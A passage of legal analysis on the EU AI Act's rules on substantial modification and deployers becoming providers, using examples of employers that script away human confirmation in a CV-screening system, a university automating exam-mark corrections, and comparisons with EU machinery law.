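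Providers have an incentive to write such statements. CERRE points out that a provider can choose how much its first assessment covers, and that this choice affects who bears the burden of reassessing the system after later changes. If the conditions reading prevails, a narrow purpose shifts some of that burden to customers. A provider might add conditions that it expects customers to ignore. It would still have to design for foreseeable misuse, so it could not escape responsibility entirely.

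The intent reading is more convincing if the confirmation step appears only in the manual's operating chapter and the provider describes the product everywhere else as "software for screening applications". It is also more convincing if the employer only cuts its recruiters from three to one, because a recruiter still decides on each proposal, although perhaps badly. An authority could reply that a decision made in 63 seconds is not a real decision. But if such rushed decisions changed the intended purpose, the change would happen gradually as staffing fell, and no one could say on which day the purpose became a different one.

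If the employer chooses a looser setting, whether the intended purpose changes may depend on the provider's sales material. If the provider's brochure advertised "confirm automatically below a score of 30" as a way to save time, automatic rejection was part of the intended purpose from the start, and an employer that switches it on does not change that purpose under either reading. If the provider reserved the setting for test runs, the employer's position is much closer to that of an employer with a script.

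CERRE's analysis slightly supports the intent reading. It lists "modifications to human oversight arrangements" among changes that may affect compliance with the high-risk requirements, a separate ground for substantial modification, and does not discuss them as changes of purpose. For changes of purpose, it assumes that a shift from one Annex III use to another is a substantial modification, but finds the position less clear when the purpose expands within a single listed use.

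CERRE's clear case is a retailer that bought a system assessed for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The retailer starts using it to evaluate existing staff for promotion, feeds it attendance and performance data, and adds a feature that analyses candidates' videos. CERRE leaves open the case of a retailer that only adjusts the scoring weights and lowers the shortlist cut-off in the vendor's configuration menu. Removing the recruiter is closer to the open case because the system stays within point 4(a). CERRE also warns against an expansive interpretation that would discourage companies from improving their systems. CERRE's project received support or input from members including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, which have an obvious interest in avoiding such an interpretation.

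### What the Commission's draft guidelines settle

The closest official statement is in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems*, published on 19 May 2026. The Commission writes that human involvement "cannot change the purpose and area" for which a provider intends a system, and so does not affect whether the system is high-risk under Article 6(2). An employer could argue in its defence that if adding a recruiter does not change the purpose, removing one should not change it either.

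Other parts of the draft would also help the employer. The European Commission considers misuse to be outside the intended purpose by definition, and expects the provider to describe that purpose clearly in all its materials. The provider must determine the intended use before the system goes on the market, so a customer's later behaviour does not affect that assessment.

Under the draft, it also matters little for classification whether a system proposes or decides. A system that evaluates candidates is high-risk under point 4(a) if it appreciably influences the decision, even if it does not determine who gets the job. One of the European Commission's examples is a tool that ranks candidates for recruiters who remain free to override it. The CV-screening system is therefore high-risk whether or not a recruiter is involved.

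But its purpose may still have changed. Classification depends only on whether a system's purpose includes a use listed in Annex III, and many different purposes can include the same listed use. For example, a system for shortlisting shop assistants and one for testing pilots' eyesight both come under point 4(a), but they have different purposes. For substantial modifications, Article 3(23) refers to the purpose "for which the AI system has been assessed", which can be much more specific than a use listed in Annex III.

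The Commission's statement was also meant to prevent providers from avoiding the high-risk rules for a system "simply by adding to it a requirement for human involvement". In *EU AI Act draft Commission guidelines classification high risk AI systems*, the law firm Addleshaw Goddard likewise reads the passage to mean that human intervention does not by itself take a system out of Annex III. It would be odd if a rule against using a human reviewer to avoid these obligations also protected an employer that removed the reviewer.

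The European Commission does connect human involvement with purpose in the next paragraph of the draft. A provider that claims an exemption from high-risk status must consider which tasks it intends the system to perform. The Commission relates those tasks to the intended purpose, "including its context and the conditions of use", and concludes that the type and degree of human involvement may therefore be relevant. This is close to the conditions reading, although the Commission applies it only to exemptions.

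The draft therefore gives the intent reading some support, but less than the sentence about human involvement would if read alone. The draft is also not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The European Commission leaves the details of Article 25 to separate guidelines, which it is still preparing.

The draft also does not seem to be final. According to *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026*, a blog post by the vendor Secure Privacy, the Commission extended the consultation to 23 July and said it would adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026.

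### Exemptions that depend on human review

Human review can determine whether other systems are high-risk, although a recruiter makes no difference to the classification of the CV-screening system. Article 6(3) exempts an Annex III system if the provider intends it only for one of four limited roles: performing a narrow procedural task, improving the result of a completed human activity, detecting patterns in past decisions, or preparing for an assessment that someone else will make. The idea behind all four is that the system does not materially influence the outcome of a decision.

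The European Commission interprets these exemptions narrowly, and the law firm Osborne Clarke expects them to be narrower than many providers anticipate (*European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification*, 2026). The provider decides whether an exemption applies. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, it must document its reasons before the system goes on the market and register the system in an EU database. If the system is exempt, the high-risk obligations apply to neither the provider nor the deployer, so the deployer has no duties under Article 26.

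The CV-screening system cannot qualify for the exemption. Scoring applicants is more than a narrow procedural task, and recommending an outcome for each one is more than preparation. The system also profiles applicants, and an Annex III system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling means automated processing of personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, such as their performance at work, reliability or behaviour.

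Human review matters most for systems that detect patterns in past decisions. Under Article 6(3)(c), such a system must not be meant to replace or influence a completed human assessment "without proper human review". The European Commission gives the example of a tool that flags when a teacher who has always given high grades for an assignment suddenly gives low ones to a group of students who completed it in the same way. A human assessor then investigates and may correct the grades, but the tool never changes them itself.

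In the Commission's view, the first assessment must be complete before the tool runs, and the tool may only compare that assessment with earlier decisions. It must not derive criteria from those decisions and propose its own assessment. "Proper" review must be meaningful and comprehensive, so the reviewer must consider both the tool's result and what the first assessor took into account. To make this possible, the tool should flag and explain each discrepancy.

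This exemption is harder to use because it excludes profiling, and a tool that looks for unusual decisions can easily end up evaluating the people who made them. The European Commission gives the example of a system that looks for deviations from past hiring patterns and also evaluates the personal characteristics of the recruiters who conduct the interviews. The system could otherwise have met the condition in Article 6(3)(c), but it is high-risk because it profiles the recruiters.

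By contrast, the Commission accepts a hiring audit that uses anonymised data on completed decisions. It also accepts the tool that tracks teachers' grading, without explaining why this is not profiling the teachers. Perhaps the tool evaluates the grades and not the person, but that is a fine distinction. A provider that wants to rely on the exemption would be safer if its tool had no data on which teacher gave which grade.

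### When a deployer drops the review

Suppose a university buys a tool to check exam marks after teachers finish marking. The tool receives the marks under code numbers, without the names of students or teachers. It compares them with the department's earlier marks for the same assignment and flags groups of papers with unusually high or low marks. The provider's materials require a second examiner to reread every flagged paper, together with the teacher's comments, before any mark changes. The provider treats the tool as exempt under Article 6(3)(c) because of this review, and registers it.

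In one exam session, the tool flags 60 of 600 papers. At 10 minutes per paper, the second examiner needs 10 hours. The university decides this is too expensive, so its IT department writes a script that moves every flagged mark to the historical average. The script changes final grades, and nobody rereads the papers.

Article 25(1)(c) applies if someone modifies the intended purpose of a system that is on the market and not high-risk, in a way that makes it high-risk. The university's tool was on the market and exempt. With the script, it helps determine students' final grades, which is a high-risk use under point 3(b) of Annex III, and it replaces the teachers' assessment without proper review. A tool sold for that purpose would not qualify for the exemption. The remaining question is whether the university has modified the intended purpose.

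On the conditions reading, the university changed the intended purpose by removing the second examiner, because review by that examiner was part of the purpose. The university is therefore the provider of a high-risk system and must meet a provider's obligations, including a conformity assessment. It is unlikely to have planned for that assessment when it wrote a short script.

On the intent reading, the university has only misused the tool. The tool remains exempt because the exemption depends on what the system is meant to do, and the provider still intends a second examiner to check every flagged paper. Article 26 therefore does not apply. Unlike an employer that removes a recruiter from a high-risk system, the university breaches no duty under the Act to follow the instructions. Other law might protect the students, but nobody would have any high-risk obligations under the Act, even though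 those obligations were lifted because of human review.

This gap makes the conditions reading much stronger for exempt systems than for the CV-screening system. The main objection to that reading is also weaker here, because skipping a software update or a training session would leave the tool exempt and so would not make the university a provider. Only a departure that removes the basis of the exemption and makes the system high-risk would do that. The university can still object that the exemption refers to the provider's intention and that it should not face heavy obligations based on a disputed definition. No court has decided between these arguments.

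An authority may be able to use the provider's own documented assessment, which under the European Commission's draft should describe the tool's intended purpose and explain which exemption applies and why. If the provider wrote that the tool is exempt because an examiner reviews every flag, it is hard to argue that the review was unrelated to the purpose.

However, the university may never have seen that file. Article 13 requires instructions only for high-risk systems, so it does not oblige the provider of an exempt tool to tell customers which safeguard the exemption depends on. The Commission encourages but does not require deployers to check the EU database when they buy a system. A university could therefore become a provider without realising it, since Article 25(1)(c) does not make knowledge a condition.

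The result is different if the provider built the automatic correction itself, for example as an "apply corrections automatically" option that its website recommends to large departments. The tool was then probably never exempt, because the provider intended it to change marks without review, and the university would have used it as intended. The European Commission takes a similar view of providers that exclude high-risk uses in their terms of service but promote them elsewhere. Under Article 80, an authority can require the provider to correct the classification, and it can fine a provider that misclassified the system to avoid the high-risk rules.

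The case is harder if the university keeps the second examiner but allows only one hour for all 60 papers. One minute each is hardly enough to reread them, so the review is no longer "proper" in the Commission's sense. Yet the university has not changed the software or abolished the review, and it would be strange if one understaffed exam session made it a provider. An authority would have a better case if the university had told the examiner to accept every flag, because this would show that it no longer wanted a review.

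Human follow-up can matter even where the exemption does not mention it. The European Commission accepts that a tool performs a narrow procedural task when it checks applicants' bar membership numbers against official registers. The tool returns "confirmed" or "not confirmed", and HR or legal staff follow up any problems. If a law firm instead automatically rejects every applicant marked "not confirmed", someone can lose the job over one mistyped digit. The Commission exempted the tool partly because it does not filter candidates, but the same check now excludes people. The firm could reply that its own rejection rule does the filtering and that the tool's purpose is unchanged. The draft treats several AI systems as one if their joint output materially influences an individual decision, but a simple rule that rejects every "not confirmed" result is probably not an AI system.

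## Whether the deployer becomes a provider

The CV-screening system is high-risk with or without a recruiter, so an employer that removes the recruiter cannot become a provider in the way the university might. However, Article 25(1)(b) could apply. Under that rule, a deployer counts as the provider of a high-risk system if it makes a substantial modification to the system after it has gone on the market or into service, and the system remains high-risk. According to *Recital 84*, the deployer then assumes "all the relevant obligations". This happens without a declaration by any authority, and whether or not the deployer intended or noticed it.

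### The definition of a substantial modification

Osborne Clarke's marked-up Act shows that the 2026 amendment did not change the definition of "substantial modification" in Article 3(23). A substantial modification is a change to an AI system, made after the system went on the market or into service, that the provider did not foresee or plan in its initial conformity assessment. The change must also either affect the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or modify the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

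The timing of the change will rarely be in doubt. If the employer asks the provider to leave out the confirmation step before delivery, the system is not changed later, and the provider must assess the version it supplies. Who makes the change can matter more, because Article 25(1)(b) treats whoever modifies the system as a provider, whether that is a deployer, a distributor, an importer or another third party. If the provider's own engineer removes the step at a customer's request, the provider has probably modified its own system and must reassess it. A freelancer whom the employer pays to write a script is also a third party, but acts on the employer's behalf, so an authority would more naturally treat the change as the employer's own.

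The high-risk requirements in Articles 8 to 15 include human oversight (Article 14), so a change that weakens oversight can be a substantial modification even if the intended purpose stays the same. The dispute about intended purpose therefore matters less for the CV-screening system than for the university's exam tool. If removing the confirmation step affects compliance with Article 14, nobody has to decide whether the recruiter's involvement was part of the intended purpose.

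The definition requires only that compliance "is affected", and the European Commission's *Recital 128* page uses the broader phrase "may affect". If the employer removes the confirmation step but builds a page where recruiters can reverse any rejection within a day, the system might still satisfy Article 14. The employer could then argue that compliance is affected only if the system no longer complies. But a new conformity assessment is meant to determine whether the modified system complies, so it would serve no purpose if it were required only for systems already known to fail. The broader reading therefore seems right, although a recital cannot widen an article, so a remote possibility of an effect is probably not enough.

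Taken literally, "affected" also includes improvements, such as a second confirmation step that the employer programs itself. It would be odd to make an employer a provider for adding one. CERRE suggests that official guidance should focus on new functions that create new or heightened risks, and on significant effects on performance, bias, robustness or interpretability. An extra confirmation step would normally involve neither.

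### Disabling a control

Disabling a control fits the definition of a substantial modification best. Suppose the employer's IT department edits the software after sale so that it no longer waits for a recruiter's confirmation before sending a rejection. The provider did not plan for this change and relied on the confirmation step. Removing that step affects compliance with Article 14 because the recruiter can no longer stop a rejection before it goes out.

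The employer's later changes could affect compliance even if the provider built the control in before sale, as Article 14(3)(a) requires. The employer might reply that nothing it does later can undo the provider's compliance. But the requirements in Articles 8 to 15 mostly concern how the provider designs, tests and documents the system, so on that view hardly any later change could affect compliance, and half of the definition would be useless.

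A confirmation script, a separate program that clicks the button as a person would, is a less clear case because it may not change the provider's software. The employer could say that it has changed its own way of working, not the system. It could add that the Act already classes this as reasonably foreseeable misuse, which includes use that results from "interaction with other systems".

Recital 128 supports the authority's case. It lists a change of operating system as an example of a change that may affect compliance, and the operating system is not normally part of the provider's own code. So a change to the software around an AI system can count as a change to the system. The script also changes what the installed system does, which used to stop at every proposed rejection and now never stops. A court would probably look at that behaviour and not at which file was edited, because otherwise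 an employer could avoid provider status by using a script instead of editing the software. Still, an authority would have an easier case against an employer that edited the software.

The word "foreseen" could also make an employer's status depend on how careful its provider was. A provider's risk management must cover reasonably foreseeable misuse, so a careful provider may have noted in its file that busy customers could use a script to automate the confirmation click. On a literal reading, the provider has then foreseen the change, and the employer does not become a provider. An employer that wrote the same script would become one if its provider had been careless. It makes more sense to read "foreseen or planned" as meaning that the provider assessed the system with the change and found that it complied. A note warning against the script would then not be enough, because it does not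 show that the system complies when the script is running. Recital 128 indirectly supports this reading, because it exempts changes in learning systems only if the provider has pre-determined and assessed them.

### Choosing a setting that the provider supplied

An employer that switches on "confirm automatically below a score of 30" may not have changed the system at all, because the software already had this option when it went on sale. In his CERRE paper, Daniel Schnurr of the University of Regensburg leaves the question open in his example of a retailer that adjusts scoring weights through the vendor's interface. He thinks this may change the system's risk profile even though the code and training data stay the same. He wants guidance on whether it is a substantial modification or whether a sufficiently broad initial assessment can cover it.

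Whether the employer becomes a provider depends largely on what the original provider assessed. If the provider tested the system with automatic confirmation switched on, recorded the results and allowed the setting in its instructions, it planned for this use and the employer remains a deployer. If the provider assumed in its assessment that a recruiter would confirm every rejection, an employer who switches on automatic confirmation is using a version of the system that nobody has assessed, which may be legally equivalent to editing the software.

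An authority can check this in the provider's technical documentation. Annex IV of the Act, as Osborne Clarke reproduces it, requires the documentation to include an assessment of the human oversight measures needed under Article 14, a basic description of the user interface and, where applicable, a detailed description of pre-determined changes. If the documentation describes the switch as part of the interface but assesses oversight only with the switch off, the provider knew the option existed but hardly planned for anyone to use it on real applicants.

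A provider may also have assessed a setting for only some of the values it allows. Suppose it tested automatic confirmation of rejections for scores up to 30, but the menu accepts any number up to 100. An employer receives 400 applications a day. With the threshold at 30, 100 applications fall below it and 1% of the rejections are wrong, or one a day. The employer then raises the threshold to 60, a value the provider did not foresee when it assessed the setting. Now 280 applications fall below the threshold and 5% of the rejections are wrong, so 14 people a day wrongly lose their chance of the job.

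If the employer raises the threshold by five points every two months, the threshold reaches 60 after a year, though no single change looks large. CERRE suggests periodic checks on whether a series of small updates has added up to a substantial modification as a possible remedy for this drift, but warns that they would add to the compliance burden. The Act does not provide for such checks.

Article 43(4) expressly exempts planned changes, but only for systems that continue to learn after sale. Under the version on the European Commission's *Article 43* page, a change to such a system is not a substantial modification if the provider pre-determined it at the initial assessment and described it in the technical documentation. CERRE adds that the changes must stay within the limits of the risk assessment. The exception does not cover a menu setting, because changing a setting is not a form of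 learning. The employer does not need the exception if the provider assessed the setting, since Article 3(23) excludes foreseen changes for every kind of system.

If a system continues to learn in use, removing the recruiter can also change what it learns. For example, a CV-screening system might retrain every month on the recruiters' corrections. Once a script confirms every proposal, there are no corrections, and the system is retrained as if all its proposals had been right. The provider may well have planned for monthly retraining, but is unlikely to have planned for retraining on the system's own unchecked output. In that case, the exception would cover neither the script nor the resulting changes to the system.

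Customers rarely see a provider's technical documentation, but they do see the instructions for use, which under Article 13(3)(c) must list any changes that the provider pre-determined at the initial assessment. An employer that finds the setting listed there probably does not become a provider by using it. If it is not listed, the employer would be wise to ask the provider in writing whether the assessment covered it.

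An employer might switch the setting on in good faith, without asking about it, when the provider has forgotten to assess it. Article 25(1)(b) has no exception for innocent deployers. But a system whose menu allows an unassessed level of oversight may never have complied with Article 14, and an authority could pursue the provider for that. Pursuing the provider seems the better answer if neither the menu nor the instructions warned the employer. The provider would otherwise escape responsibility for that employer's system because of its own omission.

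### Thinning the staffing

When an employer cuts its recruiters from three to one, oversight gets worse, and the provider may not have foreseen the cut. But it is hard to call this a change to an AI system, because the Act defines an AI system as "a machine-based system" and recruiters are not part of the machine.

Even if a court accepted that a staffing cut is a change, it is not clear that the cut affects compliance with Article 14. For measures the deployer carries out, Article 14(3)(b) requires the provider to identify what the deployer should do. If the provider's instructions call for, for example, three minutes of careful review per application, the provider has still identified that measure after the employer stops carrying it out. Article 26 covers the employer's failure to do so.

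Article 3(23) requires a change to the system, whether the change affects compliance or the intended purpose. An authority could argue from Recital 128 that a new purpose is enough by itself, because the recital calls for a new assessment when a change may affect compliance "or when the intended purpose of the system changes". On that reading, if human review is part of the purpose, an employer could become a provider by abolishing that review in a memo. But the article prevails over the recital, so the system itself must change.

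The CERRE paper, by contrast, proposes that guidance should sort the changes that may alter a system's risk profile into four layers: the model, the system around it, the safeguards, and organisation and accountability. It puts changes to oversight arrangements in the last layer, along with shifts in responsibility for monitoring and transfers of control between provider and deployer. A cut from three recruiters to one could belong in that layer.

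However, the list is a proposal for future guidelines, and the paper does not claim that every change on it is a substantial modification. It recommends separate lists of changes that do and do not qualify. "Oversight arrangements" could also refer mainly to software changes, such as deleting a review step. CERRE's corporate supporters have an interest in a narrow definition, but that interest would, if anything, have kept oversight arrangements off the list. The paper also states that these supporters bear no responsibility for its contents.

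If staffing cuts are excluded, an employer that writes a script to click "confirm" may become a provider, while an employer that tells an intern to click "confirm" on everything does not. This is awkward because applicants fare no better with the intern. But a conformity assessment examines the system, and if the software has not changed, a new assessment would have nothing new to examine. The employer with the intern still breaches Article 26.

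### What a new provider has to do

A deployer that becomes a provider takes on the duties in Article 16. It must ensure that the system meets all the high-risk requirements, including those on training data, accuracy and cybersecurity that are unrelated to the oversight step it removed. It must have a quality management system, and it must prepare complete technical documentation and keep it for ten years. It must also put its name and address on the system, sign an EU declaration of conformity, affix the CE marking and, for most Annex III systems, register in the EU database. If the system later turns out not to comply, the new provider must correct, withdraw or disable it.

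The employer also needs a new conformity assessment. Article 43(4) requires one "regardless of whether the modified system is intended to be further distributed" or stays with the current deployer, so the employer needs one even if it never meant to sell the system. Recital 128 also treats the modified system as a new AI system. The employer may not have to repeat every test, because general EU product guidance, as CERRE notes, lets a company keep test results that the change does not affect.

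Like the original provider, the employer can do this assessment itself, by checking its quality management system against Article 17 and the technical documentation against the high-risk requirements. A casino that modified its face-matching system would have to involve an outside body as long as no harmonised standards cover the requirements. It would also have to keep the second reviewer, because Article 14(5) requires two people whoever the provider is.

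These duties are a poor fit for an employer that has only written a twenty-line script, because it would have to document how someone else trained a model it has never seen. In practice it will have done none of this, so it breaches several provider duties, as well as Article 26, as soon as it starts the script. Provider status therefore adds work and further infringements, but the maximum fine for each of these breaches is the same as for a breach of Article 26.

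### The original provider's release

When a deployer becomes the provider, the original provider is no longer the provider of "that specific AI system" (Article 25(2)), meaning only the modified one. If 200 companies use the CV-screening system and one edits it, the original provider remains responsible towards the other 199.

In return, the original provider must help the new one. The 2026 amendment rewrote this duty and added a list of what it includes where relevant: making available enough technical documentation to assess compliance, informing the new provider about known limitations and failure modes, and giving it targeted technical access, including for testing and validation. For the employer, this might mean the test results for applicants with career gaps, a warning that the system misreads foreign diplomas, and a test account for trying out the modified version. Article 25(5)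 protects trade secrets, so the original provider can probably withhold some of what the employer wants to see. CERRE wants guidance on where the limits are.

Article 25(2), on the same European Commission page, exempts an original provider from the duty to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. This exception fits an exempt system, such as the university's exam tool, but not the CV-screening system, which is already high-risk. The CV-screening system's original provider could argue that the employer has in a sense created another high-risk system, because recital 128 treats a modified system as new, but that reading is strained. The better view is that a provider of a high-risk system cannot avoid the duty to cooperate by forbidding modifications in its terms.

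Even for the exam tool, the exception is badly drafted. It disapplies "this paragraph", which also contains the rule releasing the original provider. Read literally, a provider that forbids high-risk use would remain the provider after the university changed the tool, so its warning would leave it worse off. The legislators can hardly have wanted that. *Recital 86*, a copy of the recital on this rule from the German data protection company DATUREX, limits the effect of the express exclusion to the duty to cooperate and releases the original provider either way.

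CERRE also asks what form such an exclusion must take and whether the provider has to back it up with technical safeguards. A lawyer might consider an exclusion on page 40 of the terms of service "clearly specified" even if the university's IT department would not.

An original provider may have duties to the employer under a separate provision, Article 25(4). CERRE's *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), a companion paper, describes this provision, which requires written agreements between the provider of a high-risk system and the companies that supply its components, tools or services. If the original provider keeps hosting the software that the employer has modified, it may be a supplier to the employer's system, and would then have to agree in writing on the information and technical access that the employer needs. Article 25(4) has no exception for companies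 that have forbidden high-risk use, and it is unclear whether the exception in Article 25(2) also applies.

All of this assumes that the original provider knows about the modification. CERRE finds no direct duty on the company that modifies a system to notify the original provider, and considers it unclear whether providers must monitor what customers do with their systems. An employer with a script has good reason not to disclose it, and may not know that it has become a provider.

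If the original provider later discovers that the system gives low scores to applicants who took parental leave, it must correct the fault and inform its deployers. The employer with the script is legally no longer one of those deployers, because it is now the provider of its own system. The original provider will probably warn this employer anyway, since it still has it on the customer list. But if the warning does not arrive, it is hard to say whose duty it was to send it. The employer is also not monitoring the modified system, although it has a duty to do so.

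One can object that the release rewards providers for what their customers do. A provider that builds a weak safeguard stops being responsible for the system as soon as a customer bypasses it. The provider might even prefer customers to tamper, since it would then be responsible for fewer systems. In a dispute, the provider would argue that the script was a substantial modification, and the employer would argue that it was only misuse.

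The objection has some force, but the release is narrower than it looks. "No longer" suggests that the release applies only from the modification onwards, so an authority could still act against the original provider for faults that the system had when it was sold. A flimsy lock would be such a fault if tampering was foreseeable, and the provider's other customers have the same lock in their systems. It would also be unfair to hold a provider responsible for a system that someone else has rebuilt. Making both companies responsible until the new provider completed its assessment would have closed the gap in the parental leave example, but the Act does not do this.

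### Lawful routes to lighter oversight

The simplest way for an employer to get fewer confirmations without a script is to ask the original provider. The provider can test automatic confirmation for low scores, decide under what conditions it is safe enough, and change the instructions. If the provider had not planned for this change in its initial assessment and it is a substantial modification, the provider has to carry out a new assessment under Article 43(4). The employer remains a deployer and follows the new instructions. This works best if many customers want the same change, because the provider then has a reason to pay for the assessment.

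A provider can also plan for lighter oversight from the start. For example, its initial assessment could specify that recruiters confirm every rejection for the first six months. After that, a customer may switch on automatic confirmation for scores below 30 if its recruiters have overturned fewer than 1 in 200 of the rejections proposed at those scores. The switch would then be a planned change. CERRE similarly considers a hospital system update that the provider had announced in a "pre-declared change control plan" unlikely to be a substantial modification when judged on its own. However, a low overturn rate may mean either that the proposals are sound or that recruiters have stopped reading them. Planted errors of the kind that AESIA describes would help to tell which.

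If the original provider refuses, the employer can choose to become a provider itself. Article 14 requires effective oversight in proportion to the risk but does not require a person to confirm every decision, and the employer may reach a different conclusion from the original provider if it has the evidence.

Suppose a hospital group has used the system to hire nurses for two years. The system proposed 6,000 rejections because the applicant had no nursing licence, and recruiters overturned three of them. The group now wants to automate only these rejections. Recruiters would still confirm all other rejections, check a random sample of the automatic ones every week, and reconsider any case at the applicant's request. The group tests this arrangement, documents the results and assesses the modified system. This arrangement could well satisfy Article 14, and it would free recruiters for applications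 that need judgement. The group could not use the same figures to justify automating every rejection, because they cover only whether an applicant has a licence, which is a yes-or-no question. Other law, especially data protection law on automated decisions, applies whatever the assessment concludes.

The group must complete the conformity assessment before it automates the rejections. If it automates them first, it breaches Article 26(1) by using the original system contrary to its instructions, and it is also a provider that has not done a conformity assessment. Once it has assessed the modified system, it writes its own instructions for use, and Article 26(1) binds it to those.

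The order creates a practical difficulty because the group needs the original provider's documentation to carry out the assessment, but the original provider's duty to cooperate under Article 25(2) arises only after the modification has created a new provider. The group could perhaps modify a test copy and claim the documents on that basis, though it is doubtful whether a copy that processes no real applications counts as a modified system already in service. Securing access to the documentation in the purchase contract would be safer.

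This route also lets the group judge whether it needs recruiters, even though it saves money by using fewer of them. No outside body checks the assessment before the system is used. The original provider also assessed its own system, but its customers might complain about bad results, whereas rejected applicants have little influence over an employer. The Act does require the group to sign a declaration of conformity, register the system and hand over its file if an authority asks. These requirements give applicants limited protection, but they would have much less if the group had used a script and documented nothing.

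### Older systems and "significant changes"

A system that was on the market before the high-risk rules start to apply stays exempt unless its design changes significantly on or after the start date. The commentary *Article 111* puts that date at 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems. An employer that bought the CV-screening system in 2026 stays outside the rules if it edits out the confirmation step in November 2027, but may come under them if it makes the same edit in January 2028. This gives employers a reason to remove controls early, although the advantage ends in 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

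Whether the January edit is a "significant change" depends on recital 177. In the text reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, the recital treats that term as equivalent "in substance" to substantial modification. But part of the definition of substantial modification cannot apply to an older system, because its provider never had to carry out an initial conformity assessment and so there is no record of what the provider foresaw or planned for one. CERRE describes the same difficulty for general-purpose AI systems, which also lack an assessed baseline.

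A court could treat every later change to an older system as unforeseen and ask only whether the change affects compliance. Or it could use the provider's manuals and design documents from the time of sale in place of the missing assessment. The words "in substance" allow either approach. The second seems fairer to employers, because they could keep using options that the original manual described.

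Article 111(2) refers only to changes in *design*, whereas the recital mentions "design or intended purpose". The article prevails here too, so an employer that gives an older system a new purpose without altering it probably stays exempt. Removing the lock from the software changes the design, but switching on an existing menu option probably does not, because the option was always part of the design. A script that runs beside the software is a less clear case, though the employer has a better argument here than under Article 3(23) because it can say that the system's design is unchanged.

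If the edit counts as a significant change, an employer that had no high-risk obligations takes on those of a deployer. It also takes on those of a provider, because a significant change is in substance a substantial modification. Releasing the original provider is easier to defend in this case than for newer systems. Otherwise, a company that sold a lawful product in 2026 might have to bring it up to the Act's standard because one customer edited it two years later. The original provider must still cooperate, but it may have little to hand over, since it had no duty to write the technical documentation when it developed the system.

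## How other EU product laws treat disabled safeguards and modified products

CERRE traces the AI Act's idea of a substantial modification to the New Legislative Framework, the common approach behind EU safety rules for goods such as machinery, lifts and toys. Customers have long rebuilt such goods or disabled their safeguards, and EU legislators have had to decide when a customer who does so takes on the manufacturer's duties. Each law has its own definition, so their answers cannot settle whether an employer that uses a confirmation script becomes a provider under the AI Act. But they show which solutions the legislators knew when they wrote the Act, and which they left out.

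### The Blue Guide's three criteria

The general test is in the European Commission's *The ‘Blue Guide’ on the implementation of EU product rules 2022* (2022), a non-binding notice on how to apply the EU's product laws. As Cooley (2022) explains, the 2022 edition reduced the guidance on modified products to a three-point test. A product counts as new if:

1. someone has modified its original performance, purpose or type, and the initial risk assessment did not foresee this;
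2. the nature of the hazard has changed or the level of risk has increased; and
3. someone makes the product available on the market, or puts it into service if the relevant law covers that too.

A change creates a new product under the Blue Guide only if it meets all three criteria. The AI Act's definition is broader, because an effect on compliance or a new purpose is enough, even if the risk does not rise. Adding a second confirmation step to the CV-screening system would clearly not create a new product under the Blue Guide, because it lowers the risk.

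The confirmation script would probably meet the Blue Guide's test. The system used to propose rejections and now issues them, which changes its performance. Wrong rejections that recruiters used to catch now go out, so the risk has increased. The AI Act also covers putting a system into service for one's own use. The employer's best argument is that the provider foresaw such a script as misuse, but this depends on the disputed meaning of "foreseen". Cutting the number of recruiters from three to one also raises the risk, but it doesn't change the product's performance, purpose or type.

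According to the law firm CMS, someone who creates a new product by modifying an existing one must meet the same requirements as an original manufacturer, but maintenance is largely exempt. CERRE notes that the Blue Guide has a similar test for software, and updates and repairs can count as maintenance if they do not affect compliance.

### A factory that bypasses a guard

From January 2027, the Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will make a similar test legally binding. Article 3(16) defines a substantial modification as a physical or digital change, made after sale, that the manufacturer did not foresee or plan and that affects safety by creating a new hazard or increasing an existing risk. The hazard or risk must also call for either new guards or protective devices that require changes to the existing safety control system, or additional measures for stability or mechanical strength.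 Under Article 18, anyone who makes such a modification becomes the manufacturer, except a non-professional who modifies a machine for their own use.

Suppose a factory has a cutting machine with a gate around the blade. A switch stops the blade whenever a worker opens the gate. Material jams 30 times a shift, and each stop and restart takes 2 minutes, so the factory loses an hour per shift. A supervisor tapes a spare key into the switch. The blade now keeps running when the gate is open, and workers clear jams beside the moving blade.

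The tape is a physical change that the manufacturer did not plan, and it greatly increases the risk. But it does not obviously meet the last condition, because the machine already has a guard that would work if somebody removed the key, and so doesn't need a new one. The better reading is therefore that the factory has not made a substantial modification and does not become a manufacturer. An authority could reply that the machine, as it now runs, has no effective guard and so requires one, but that stretches the word "addition" to cover restoring an existing guard.

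The result changes if the factory permanently removes the gate and installs a robot arm to feed the blade. The arm creates new hazards, so the factory has to install a light curtain (a sensor that stops the machine when someone reaches through it) and connect it to the safety controls. This is a substantial modification, which makes the factory the machine's manufacturer and requires it to assess the machine. A factory that only uses tape does not have these duties, even though it is less careful.

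The factory with the tape still breaks its duties as an employer under Directive 2009/104/EC, which sets minimum requirements for work equipment and takes effect through national law. Article 3 requires employers to ensure that workers can use the equipment without harm to their safety or health. Article 4 requires employers to provide equipment that meets the applicable requirements and to keep it at that level throughout its working life. Where workers could touch dangerous moving parts, Annex I requires guards or protective devices that are not easy to remove or disable.

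The employer's position is much the same if a worker taped the key in without being told to. The EU's framework directive on health and safety at work, 89/391/EEC, forbids workers from arbitrarily disconnecting safety devices, but it also says that workers' duties do not affect the employer's responsibility. Article 26(1) of the AI Act is less strict with a deployer whose employee acts without its knowledge.

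The two laws also differ in where the standard comes from. An employer must keep a guard on dangerous moving parts even if the machine's manual never mentions it. Under the AI Act, the requirement to review each rejection comes from the provider's instructions, and no annex to the Act imposes it if the provider leaves it out.

Machinery law also requires more of the manufacturer than the AI Act does. Guards must not be easy to bypass, but no provision of the AI Act specifically requires confirmation buttons to be designed so that a short script cannot click them.

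The rules on operating modes are a good comparison for looser settings. Some machines have to run with a guard open, for example during adjustment. The manufacturer may provide a mode for this, but selecting it must block all other modes. Dangerous functions may then run only while someone keeps holding a control, and only under conditions of reduced risk, such as a lower speed. A provider could build protections into a setting like "confirm automatically below a score of 30" in the same way, with a daily cap on automatic rejections, a compulsory sample for the recruiter to review and an expiry date. Article 14 of the AI Act requires measures commensurate with the risk, which may lead to a similar design, but it doesn't specify one.

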